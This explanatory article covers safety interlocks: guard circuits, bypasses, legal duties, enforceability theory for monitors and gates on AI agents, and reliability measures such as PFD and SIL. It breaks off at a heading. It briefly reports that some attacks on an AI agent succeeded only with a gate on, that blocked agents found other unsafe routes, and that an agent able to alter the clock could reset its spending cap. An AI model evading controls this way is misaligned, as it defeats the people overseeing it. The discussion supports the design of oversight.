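# Safety interlocks that block or compel automated behaviour, and the legal expectations they create

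## What a safety interlock is and who answers for it

A safety interlock is a control that prevents or forces an action when a fixed condition is met, regardless of what the user wants or the controlled system would otherwise do. A microwave oven has one that shuts it off when someone opens the door. Factory presses, railway junctions, radiotherapy machines and the computers that match orders on stock exchanges also have interlocks, and software developers now put similar controls around AI agents that can delete files or send money. Engineers fit an interlock where they do not want safety to depend on somebody making the right choice at the moment of danger. Lawyers usually deal with interlocks after an injury, when they ask who should have fitted the device, kept it working or left it alone.

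### The chain from sensor to final element

The research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, IFA (2017), gives designers an example circuit for a machine with dangerous moving parts behind a hinged guard. Two position switches beside the guard together form the sensor. Opening the guard forces one switch's contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. The other switch has a contact of the opposite kind, which stays closed only while the shut guard presses on it. Both switches feed a safety module, which is the logic and supplies the motor only while both indicate that the guard is closed. The module controls two contactors, which are heavy electrically operated switches in the motor's supply line. They are the final element, the part that produces the physical effect. When the guard opens, the module stops powering the contactors, which then disconnect the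 motor so that it can no longer produce torque.

The circuit has two switches and two contactors so that the protection still works if a single part breaks. The module compares the two switches, and if they disagree, one of them has failed. Before each start it also checks that both contactors dropped out the last time, and if one has stuck, the start button has no effect. Simpler circuits in the same collection connect one switch directly to one contactor. The wiring serves as the logic, and the failure of either part can remove the protection. IFA notes that one of these simpler circuits does not detect when somebody removes the guard, because nothing is then left to push the switch. The circuit responds to the position of a small cam, which usually, but not always, indicates whether a hand can reach the blades.

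In a standard on machine control systems, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015) starts the safety-related part of this chain at the cam and roller of the position switch and ends it at the main contacts of the contactor. Chemical plants have the same arrangement on a larger scale. The glossary entry *safety instrumented system*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists sensors, logic solvers and final control elements, which might be a pressure gauge, a dedicated controller and a valve. In software, the sensor may be a few lines of code that read an account balance, the logic a comparison with a limit, and the final element the code that passes a payment on or drops it.

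### Blocks, compelled actions and mere warnings

*Safety of machinery* (2024), ISO's standard on guard interlocks, defines an interlocking guard as one that prevents a machine's dangerous functions from operating until the guard is closed, and triggers a stop command if the guard opens while they are running. The interlock blocks operation in the first case and itself starts a compelled action, the stop, in the second.

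Many interlocks either block an action or compel one, but not both. US rules for mechanical presses, reprinted in the trade magazine ISHN's *OSHA general industry machinery and machine guarding*, describe a movable barrier that only blocks. The press stroke cannot begin until the barrier encloses the working area. The same rules describe a presence-sensing device that compels the press to stop. It creates a field in front of the press and, when a hand or tool enters the field, releases the clutch and applies the brake. The Fabricator's *Interlocks as machine safety devices* describes a similar control on a snow thrower, which shuts off the engine or brakes the blade when the user lets go to reach into the chute. Process engineers make the same distinction in different terms. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* separates functions that take a plant to a safe condition from "permissive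 functions", which let a process move forward only when specified conditions allow.

A permissive allows an action but does not order it. Under ISO's definition of a guard with a lock, closing and locking the guard allows the machine to run but does not by itself start it. Such locks suit machines that take a while to stop, because the guard stays shut until the danger has passed, blocking the person's access rather than the motor. Software usually blocks actions with a gate, which checks each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it.

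A block leaves things as they were, at least for the moment, so a mistaken one mostly causes delay, though delay can do harm, for instance in medicine. A mistaken compelled action can create a new danger, as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there and endangers the traffic behind it.

Alarms and written rules may depend on the same condition as an interlock, but they have no final element, so a person has to hear the alarm or remember the rule and then act. *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, classes warning signals, signs and written work procedures as secondary methods because they do not keep a worker's hand out of the machine. Employers may rely on them alone only where guards and protective devices are infeasible. ISO (2023) sets a similar order for designers: make the machine inherently safe,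 then add safeguards, and only then provide information for users. Rowan University's *Types of machine guards* advises that strong administrative controls and training must make up for the lack of an interlock on an adjustable guard.

OSHA also counts as secondary the "bump switch", a sensitive edge that stops the machine when it touches a person. The switch does compel an action, but by then the person is already within reach of the hazard, so having an interlock does not automatically put a machine in the better class.

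An instruction to an AI model is a written procedure rather than an interlock. Telling a model in its prompt never to delete customer records makes deletion less likely, but it doesn't block the command if the model issues it anyway. If the model's database account lacks permission to delete, the database rejects the command whether the model misread the instruction, disregarded it or never received it.

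### Safe states, overrides and bypasses

When an interlock acts, it has to leave the system in what engineers call the safe state, the condition they think does the least harm. For the machine with the hinged guard, the easy choice is standstill with the power off. For other systems, choosing the safe state takes knowledge of the process. *What is Safe state ?*, an Instrumentation Tools forum post that draws on the international standard for process plants, points out that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and that others have to pass through several conditions in order before they reach a safe one. A chemical reaction that gives off heat may need its cooling pump most when everything else should stop.

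Fail-safe design means that loss of power or signal also leads to the safe state. Designers usually achieve this by using current as the signal that operation is permitted. In the guard circuit, a cut wire, a blown fuse or an open guard stops the current to the contactors, and they drop out. US railroad rules call this the closed circuit principle. CustomsMobile's *Principle, closed circuit* reproduces the definition, in which a circuit normally carries current and any interruption puts the controlled function into "its most restrictive condition". According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, federal rules require the principle for every control circuit that affects the safety of train operation.

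The term covers only failures that look like a loss of power or signal. It does not cover a contactor whose contacts have welded together, which is why the guard circuit has a second contactor in series. Some compelled actions also need power. In IFA's circuit for a woodworking machine, cutting the supply would leave the tool spinning for too long, so an electronic brake sends direct current through the motor winding to stop the tool, within ten seconds in the example. A power cut would disable the brake as well as the drive. The same circuit has a latch that prevents the machine from restarting on its own when power returns.

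Whether the user can override an interlock is separate from whether it fails safe. A hard block is one the user cannot override. For example, no button on the guarded machine will run the motor while the guard is open. A soft block is a warning or stop that the user can override. Hospital prescribing software, for instance, might flag a tenfold dose but accept it once the doctor types a reason. Soft blocks resemble alarms because the person again makes the decision, and their effect depends largely on how much effort or thought the design requires before the user can continue.

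Typing the reason is an override, a permitted decision to proceed by a route the designers provided. A bypass disables the interlock or puts it out of service, with or without permission. A technician may do this under a written permit during repairs, or a worker in a hurry may do it with tape. ISO calls bypassing without permission "defeat", and lists screws, coins, string and wire among the likely tools. US railroad rules, again in the eCFR, allow people to interfere with a safety device during testing only if they first provide for the safety of trains by other means. Control systems can also suspend a safety function automatically for a short time, without any decision by a user. ISO calls this muting.

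An override applies to a single action, while a bypass stays in place. If someone overrides a dose warning, the software will still check the next dose. Taping a switch removes the protection for everyone who uses the machine until another person notices.

### From railway levers to legal duties

Interlocks began on the railways. A nineteenth-century signalman moved points and signals with levers, and a wrong combination could send two trains onto the same track. To prevent this, engineers connected the levers to a bed of steel bars. Pulling one lever slid a bar into place to block any other lever that would set up a conflicting route. Engineers installed an early version at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London in 1843, and John Saxby patented the interlocking of points and signals in 1856. In 1875 James Annett patented a related portable device, in which two locks share a single key. The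 key comes out of a lock only when that lock is fastened, so nobody can have both open at once. Trapped-key systems like this still have their own annex in ISO's 2024 standard.

By 1873 the London and North Western Railway had 13,000 interlocked levers. Parliament did not require interlocked signalling until the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which followed a disaster at Armagh that year. Railways could therefore buy a proven interlock for more than thirty years before the Act required one. Disputes over newer technologies often arise in a similar period, when a safety device is available but not yet required, and three branches of law apply to them.

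Statutory duty is the most direct. A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, tells certain people what they must do, and a breach can bring a penalty even if nobody is harmed. Some duties are broad. OSHA's *Machine Guarding* quotes a clause requiring US employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Other duties come close to specifying an interlock. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* requires British employers to take effective measures either to prevent access to dangerous parts of machinery or to stop those parts before any part of a person enters the danger zone. These two options match the two functions of an interlock, blocking an action and compelling one. Technical standards are voluntary, but they can acquire legal force indirectly. For instance, a manufacturer who applies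 ISO's control-system standard within its scope can benefit from a presumption that the design meets the relevant European safety requirements.

To win a negligence lawsuit, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than was reasonable, and so caused the injury. Courts judge reasonableness by the standard of care, the level of precaution they expect of a reasonable person or firm in the same position. No list of required devices fixes that level in advance, so a court can find a firm careless for lacking an interlock even if no statute required it.

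In many countries, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution, because liability depends more on the product than on the manufacturer's conduct. A guard switch that anyone can hold down with tape might count as defective in design even if every switch was built exactly to specification.

The claims each party faces depend on its role. The manufacturer designs and makes the system. The operator is the organisation that runs it and is legally responsible for it, often an employer, and the user is the person at the controls. (Factory manuals tend to call that person the operator, and ISO evidently means the firm by "user", since it lists supervision and permits to work among the user's measures.) Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gave each of them a separate duty. In its original wording, employers had to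 provide safe plant and systems of work, and designers and manufacturers had to make articles safe "when properly used", both so far as reasonably practicable. Employees had to take reasonable care of themselves and others. The Act also forbade anyone to interfere intentionally or recklessly with equipment provided for safety under the legislation.

The Act also reduced a supplier's duty to make a machine safe, to a reasonable extent, if the customer undertook in writing to take specified steps that would make it safe. A manufacturer could thus deliver a press without a guard to a factory that had promised in writing to fit one.

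Suppose a worker loses a finger in the machine with the hinged guard, and investigators find that someone has fixed the switches in the guard-closed position with tape and wire. A regulator would ask whether the employer had kept the protection effective. The worker's lawyer would ask whether a reasonable employer would have spotted the tape, and might also look at the manufacturer, since ISO's guard standard has a clause on reducing people's motives for defeating an interlock. If a colleague taped the switches, the ban on interference applies to that colleague. Each party has to establish what anyone could rely on the interlock to do and what the law expected of each of them once it was there, because proving that the machine had an interlock is not enough. Similar questions arise when the machine had no interlock but somebody could have built one.

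## Which rules an interlock can enforce

An interlock acts on a fixed condition, so a rule must be turned into a condition that a device or program can check before the interlock can be built. "The motor must not run while the guard is open" converts almost word for word, but better equipment would not help with "Anyone who pays must eventually receive what they paid for", because the difficulty lies in the rule itself. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules an interlock can enforce. Most of them had software monitors in mind, but their arguments apply to any device that follows a system step by step and can intervene. They assume that the interlock itself works, although real sensors and relays sometimes fail.

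### Safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that follow a running program and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. If a run of the program breaks the rule, it does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair the breach. The rule about the guard is a safety property because it is broken as soon as the motor turns with the guard open.

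The proof starts from the fact that a monitor observes only one run of a program, so the rule must be one that a single run keeps or breaks by itself. A ban on leaking information does not qualify, because whether a program's output gives away a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and that other run never took place. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so it cannot allow a breach that a later step might make up for, because the program might stop first. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet all these requirements.

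One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, once it has, stop the program if it tries to send a message. The rule is simple, but whoever writes it must identify every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones, because the monitor won't block any that are left out.

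Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop a seller's program from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program can halt. A monitor also cannot enforce the rule that no user waits forever for a resource. However long a wait has lasted, it may still end, so there is no definite moment of breach. A maximum wait of, say, 30 seconds creates such a moment and turns the rule into a safety property. A monitor that can only stop programs still cannot enforce that limit, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. It could enforce a limit of 30 program steps, though, by stopping the program.

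A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it stops some harmless runs as well, and in the extreme case it stops every run.

### Holding actions back and adding others

Stopping the program is a crude way to intervene. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed a more capable monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert one it does not. These powers correspond to an interlock's two functions, blocking and compelling.

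With edit automata, a monitor can hold back actions while the program continues as if they had gone through, then insert them once the sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases treat transactions in much the same way. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything at all to eventually write an audit record. This is not a safety property, because the program could always write the record later, so there is no point at which it has definitely broken the rule. An edit automaton can still enforce the rule by keeping every action from taking effect until the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, none of its actions affect the outside world.

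Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for a class of rules they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many points at which the actions so far obey the rule. The class includes every safety property and many other rules, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program with two resources could always open one before closing the other. It would obey the rule, because it would eventually close each resource it opened. But after the first opening, at least one resource would always be open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release the actions it is holding.

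Holding back an action also works only if the action can wait. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program receive the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come until a real email reaches someone. This limit, which Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge in their model, is often the most important one for payments, deletions and messages.

### Gates on actions that take effect at once

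In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) rebuilds the theory for AI agents that use software tools, where an action such as a bank transfer takes effect immediately and permanently. The interlock is a gate that evaluates each proposed action based on the actions that have already taken effect and any outside answers or scores.

A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if, when an agent already complies, the actions that have taken effect at every step are exactly those the agent proposed. A good gate must be both, since a gate can be sound just by blocking everything or transparent just by allowing everything. Ligatti and colleagues used the same two terms but let a monitor delay actions if the output was the same in the end, whereas Ray's version rules out delay.

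The main theorem covers any rule P that at least one course of action satisfies. In symbols:

A (T; Π)-gate can soundly and transparently enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Good(P) is the set of finite histories that have not yet broken the rule. RA stands for register automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, counters, and a few registers that store data such as a name. T is the set of tests the machine may perform, such as comparing a sum with a limit. Π is a set of yes-or-no facts that the gate receives from outside and treats as true. A gate can enforce a rule exactly when every breach becomes evident at a definite moment and the gate has enough memory and information to detect that moment before the action takes effect.

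One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine on the history and blocks any action that would take the machine into a bad state. The other half assumes, for contradiction, that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule even though a compliant continuation exists at every point along it. A transparent gate has to allow each step, because the agent might still go on to comply. It therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound.

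Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must immediately allow or block it. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to pay and confirm, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the money is gone and the gate is not sound. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this fails if the confirmation is the recipient's acknowledgement of having received the money. Substituting a different action does not help either, and Ray proves that the ability to substitute actions makes no additional rules enforceable.

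Designers can replace a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed with one that an interlock can enforce. "No payment without prior approval" is a safety property, because it moves the check ahead of the payment, which is irreversible. "No more than ten other actions between a payment and its confirmation" is another, since the interlock can block the eleventh action. Alternatively, the interlock can issue the confirmation itself, as a compelled action, if the operator's own system is able to do so.

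### A daily transfer cap, step by step

The theory is most useful for rules like a spending cap. In Ray's version, the total sent to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a cap, c. The gate keeps a running total, s, for each pair of recipient and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer of amount v, the gate blocks it if s + v > c. Otherwise, the gate allows the transfer and adds v to s. With a cap of £1,000, two days might go as follows.

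| Day | Recipient | Proposed (v) | Total so far (s) | s + v | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana | £400 | £0 | £400 | Allow |
| Monday | Ana | £500 | £400 | £900 | Allow |
| Monday | Ana | £200 | £900 | £1,100 | Block |
| Monday | Ana | £100 | £900 | £1,000 | Allow |
| Monday | Ben | £300 | £0 | £300 | Allow |
| Tuesday | Ana | £200 | £0 | £200 | Allow |

The blocked £200 does not count towards the total because it never left the account, so the £100 after it is allowed and brings the total exactly to the cap. On Tuesday the gate starts a new counter labelled "Ana, Tuesday" instead of resetting Monday's, so the counters only ever go up. The date in the label has to come from a clock that the agent can't alter, since an agent that could choose the date could give itself a new allowance with every transfer.

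The gate enforces this rule perfectly, but the rule still permits payments that the person who wrote it may not have wanted. Ana can receive £1,000 just before midnight and another £1,000 just after, and fifty recipients can receive £1,000 each on the same day.

When counters only go up, an operator can also check in advance for mistakes that stop a rule from ever blocking anything. Ray shows that a program can always work out whether a cap, a quota or a ban on sending after a user withdraws access could ever block an action. No program can do this in every case once the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the checker would have to work out whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible in general.

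### Conditions that somebody has to judge

A gate can look up a sum, a date or a name on a list. Another of Ray's rules forbids an assistant from emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but no field in an email records whether the text contains personal data. Something has to judge that, often a language model that returns a score, and the gate blocks the email when the score reaches a threshold. Such a gate will sometimes miss a violation or block a harmless email.

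Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations, and the gate has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%. On average, it correctly blocks 9.5 of the 10 violations, but it also blocks about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions. Because violations are so rare, fewer than one block in eleven stops a real one, even though both error rates sound low. Users will soon learn that most blocks are mistakes. If the gate misses violations independently, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

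Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Ray tests the theory on an artificial judge whose scores follow bell curves, centred on 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of about 0.86, this judge would miss 5% of violations and falsely block about 20% of harmless actions. Lowering the threshold to 0.17 would cut the misses to 1% but block 43% of harmless actions. The two curves would have to be about four standard deviations apart to reach the error rates in the 10,000-action example.

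The information available to a gate determines the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at each miss rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the decision rule that achieves this minimum. Combining several judges or rewriting the rule cannot lower the minimum if the information stays the same. Giving the gate more information, such as who asked for the email, may lower it.

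Proving that a gate keeps to a chosen miss rate requires examples of violations, which are scarce for the same reason that false blocks are numerous. Ray's calibration method sets the threshold from the scores of known violations. It needs at least 19 violations to certify a 5% miss rate on single actions, and with fewer it can certify only a threshold that blocks everything. All 23 judges that Ray calibrated at this target got a threshold that blocks everything.

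### Why recorded behaviour misleads

Before switching a gate on, an operator will probably want to test it on logs from when the system ran without it. The logs show how the gate would have classified past actions, but not what the system would have done after a block.

Ray proves that this gap can be large, using two imaginary systems that each propose two actions. In both, the first action is a violation half the time, and the judge's score doesn't help identify when. If the gate allows the first action, the second is harmless in both systems, so no analysis of logs recorded without a gate can tell the systems apart. If the gate blocks the first action, the second is harmless in one system, but the other system persists with a new attempt that is again a violation half the time. A gate that must never allow a violation therefore has to block the first action in both systems, and the second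 as well in the persistent system. On average, it wrongly blocks one action per run in the persistent system and half an action per run in the other.

The remedy is to run the same tasks with the gate on and off and compare the results. When Ray did this with an AI agent, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which agents prevented from taking most unsafe actions found other unsafe routes. People also work around blocks, for example by taping a guard switch.

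### Shields, which look further ahead

In Ray's model, blocking is always safe because a blocked action has no effect. This works for payments and emails, but not for a car heading for a cliff, an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The car has to brake long before the next metre would take it over the edge, because by then blocking is useless. The interlock must therefore rule out any action after which a breach might become unavoidable, even if the action itself breaks no rule. An interlock that looks ahead in this way is called a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues designed theirs for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and so may try almost anything.

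One worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield computed from these facts stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 93 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate would bring the level to 99. When the level gets too low, the shield forces the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, enough to keep it from running dry during three seconds with the valve closed.

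A program computes the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks the worst response the model allows. The program finds every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, and the shield then permits only actions certain to lead to another such state. Even the simple tank produces a game with 602 states.

A shield needs a rule in the form of a safety property, sensors for whatever the rule depends on, and a model of how the environment can behave. The model can be crude. The tank's shield, for example, has no information about how the heater's energy use varies with the water level, which the controller is meant to learn. But the model must include everything that can happen. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the tank to 102, and the guarantee would no longer hold.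 The shield can be built without knowledge of how the controller works, but it usually has to stay in place after training, because a controller whose unsafe choices were always replaced may never have learned to avoid them.

A shield of this kind blocks every action that carries any risk of a later breach, which can be most actions when outcomes are uncertain. One compromise is to tolerate a low probability of a bad outcome, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield enforcing such a limit may have to interfere with controllers that comply with it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the result of each action depends partly on chance.) In their example, a system has an even chance of arriving in either of two states, each of which offers a safe action and a disastrous one. The rule accepts disaster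 in at most half of all runs. A controller that takes the disastrous action in only one of the states complies, but one that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When a controller picks the disastrous action in the first state, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the second. To guarantee the limit, any shield must therefore interfere with at least one compliant controller.

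### Legal standards and what designers put in their place

Some legal rules convert well into conditions that software can enforce. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, do this for parts of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. They label each event by whether the enforcing program can observe, suppress or cause it. The program can suppress a use of personal data if the system always asks it for permission first, and it can cause an erasure if the system gives it a command to erase data.

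Their introductory example is the rule that an application may use someone's data for a purpose only if that person has previously consented to that purpose. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it transparently, but it does not fully capture the law. The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent and recognises other grounds for using data, so a gate that enforced only this rule would allow some unlawful uses and block some lawful ones. As Hublet and colleagues acknowledge, a tool can check automatically whether a condition is enforceable, but only a legal expert can assess whether it captures an acceptable reading of the law. They note that their preliminary study involved no legal experts.

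"Reasonable" and "proportionate" are even harder for an interlock to check than consent, because they don't refer to an event with a date. A court applying the standard of care weighs the danger against the burden of avoiding it after the fact, with evidence from both sides. A gate has to act before the harm, on whatever information it receives. An operator could ask a language model to score how reasonable an action is, but that would reintroduce misses and false blocks, which would be hard to measure because people disagree about the right answers.

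Designers therefore enforce a substitute that they hope is close enough, often a number. Legislators do this too. The GDPR tells organisations to report a data breach to the regulator "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours. The 72-hour limit gives software a deadline to apply, much as the maximum wait does in Schneider's example. But an organisation that waits 71 hours to report without a reason may still have broken the requirement to avoid undue delay, even though it met the deadline.

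Other substitutes are lists and fixed sequences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for a shop's customer-service agent. Fraud depends on intent, which the agent's software cannot observe, so the shop's policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The condition printed in the paper accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", and leaves another check to establish that the customer already has the card. A second policy requires the agent to identify customers by email address, or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. The printed condition for viewing an order covers only identification by email, so on its own it would block a customer who had properly given a name and postcode.

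Such slips are easy to make and hard to notice, because a wrong condition still runs smoothly. Language models can now draft the conditions, and Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate plain English into their rule language. But Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark for a different formal language in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations kept the original meaning.

When a standard is too vague to translate into a condition the gate can check, a designer can choose a condition so strict that only lawful actions can pass, though it will also block some lawful ones. Alternatively, the gate can require a person's approval. "No transfer above £10,000 without a recorded approval" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly. The gate then guarantees that somebody approved each transfer above that amount, but that person must judge whether the transfer is reasonable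 and can get it wrong.

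## How reliably an interlock acts when it is needed

An interlock with a well-chosen condition still protects nobody if the switch that checks the condition has seized. Most interlocks do nothing for months or years between demands, the engineering term for occasions when an interlock has to act. People notice a failed pump because the flow stops, but when an emergency shut-off valve fails, the plant runs as usual, and the emergency may be the first sign of the fault.

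A safety interlock failed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005. Petrol was flowing into a tank that had a gauge to display the fuel level in the control room and a separate high-level switch to close the incoming valves if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck soon after 3 a.m., and the switch was not working either. By 5.37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the tank's roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6 a.m., injuring over 40 people.

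Periodic testing had left the switch disabled. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official report by Britain's regulators of major hazards, explains that raising the switch's test lever simulated a full tank, but lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal between tests. The maker had not told the installers what the padlock was for, and they apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could stay in the disabled position or drop into it. The maker later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

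### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic trial meant to reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden until the interlock is needed. Some failures are detected sooner, such as when the safety module in the guard circuit detects that its two switches disagree. The rest are "dangerous undetected" failures. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the probability of such a failure keeps growing until a test reveals it and someone repairs it. Operators often have a legal duty to test, but the engineering reason is that nothing else will show whether an idle interlock still works.

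Tests also miss some faults. HSE points out that nobody can test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without using it up, and that some valves cannot close while the plant is running. If two switches protect a tank and the tester checks only that the valve shuts, the test will pass even when one switch has failed. At Buncefield, the control-room screen had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected to anything. Some supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button.

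### The average probability of failure on demand

Reliability engineers call one complete path from sensor to final element a channel. Suppose a channel has dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ per hour, and that a test every T hours finds any such failure and leads to immediate repair. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This probability climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

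PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

PFDavg stands for the average probability of failure on demand. With a failure rate of one in a million per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours), it is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. An interlock needed at a random moment would fail to act about once in 230 times.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that are needed no more than once a year, the levels are based on the average probability that the function fails dangerously when needed. For functions that are needed more often or continuously, they are based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

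| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An interlock that fails on one demand in ten lets through a tenth of the accidents it should stop. *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations*, from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower (MOM), therefore describes SIL 1 and above as reducing risk more than tenfold. The example channel's failure probability falls in the SIL 2 band, but that alone does not qualify it as SIL 2. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that the standard also sets requirements for avoiding design mistakes.

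Testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the average to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band. But each test may require stopping the plant or bypassing the interlock, and it adds a risk that someone will leave a lever in the wrong position.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous failure. If the yearly test finds only 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the 90% contribute 0.0039 to the average probability of a miss and the 10% contribute 0.0044. The total is 0.0083, nearly double the probability with a test that finds them all.

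*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) lists another of the usual assumptions, that the failure rate is constant. This assumption implies that an old valve is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, which is reasonable only if the operator replaces parts before they wear out.

### Two channels and what they share

An obvious improvement is to fit a second channel, so that the interlock acts if either one works. If the two fail independently, the probability that both are dead at time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3. In the example this comes to about 0.000026, which is 170 times better than one channel. (Squaring 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low, because both channels are most likely to be dead at the same time, late in the interval.)

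Real channels are rarely so independent. The same flood can reach both cabinets, or one technician can set both sensors wrongly. Engineers allow for this with a beta factor, β, the fraction of failures that disable all the channels together. If β is 5%, the shared failures behave like a single channel with a twentieth of the original failure rate:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.000023 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00024

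Shared failures make up only 5% of each channel's failures, but they account for about 90% of the remaining risk and drop the pair from the SIL 4 band to SIL 3. In this model, removing a shared cause would help more than adding a third channel, which would bring the total down only to about 0.00022.

Much therefore depends on β, which is hard to measure because simultaneous failures are rare. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital safety systems in nuclear plants, describes one way to estimate it. Assessors grade a system under eight headings, add up the points and divide the total by 51,000. The worst possible grades give a β of 0.3 and the best give 0.001. For the example pair, the average probability of failure is 0.0013 at the highest β, which is in the same band as a single channel, and 0.00003 at the lowest. The estimate still relies on the assessors'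 judgement, although the scoring makes that judgement easier to examine.

### Voting

A designer who uses two channels has to decide what happens when they disagree. Under "one out of two" voting, either channel can trigger the interlock. The guard circuit works this way, because either contactor can cut the motor's supply. This makes misses rare, but either channel can also cause a false block, which process engineers call a spurious trip. "Two out of two" voting requires both channels to agree. This prevents a single faulty sensor from causing a spurious trip, but a dead sensor in either channel can keep the interlock from acting.

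With "two out of three" voting, two working channels can still trigger the interlock if the third is dead, and two healthy channels outvote a false alarm from the third. The table compares the arrangements for the example channel, assuming that 5% of failures are shared. The miss figures use the formulas that *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces from the standard, simplified by assuming that only proof tests find failures and that repairs take no time. The false-trip figures assume that each channel trips falsely once every ten years and is repaired within a day.

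| Voting | Average probability of a miss | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.0044 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.00024 | One in about 5 years |
| Two out of two | 0.0088 | One in about 200 years |
| Two out of three | 0.00029 | One in about 200 years |

A two-out-of-three arrangement misses slightly more often than a one-out-of-two arrangement because more pairs of failures can defeat it. Any of three channels can fail first and either of the others second, which makes six sequences instead of two. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* shows how the standard multiplies the number of these sequences by the average time that failed channels stay failed. Shared causes again account for most of the misses, and for nearly all of the false trips in the bottom two rows.

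The right choice depends on how much harm a false trip does. Stopping a saw needlessly wastes a minute, but shutting down a chemical plant can be hazardous in itself. Frequent false trips also give staff a reason to bypass the interlock.

### Independence

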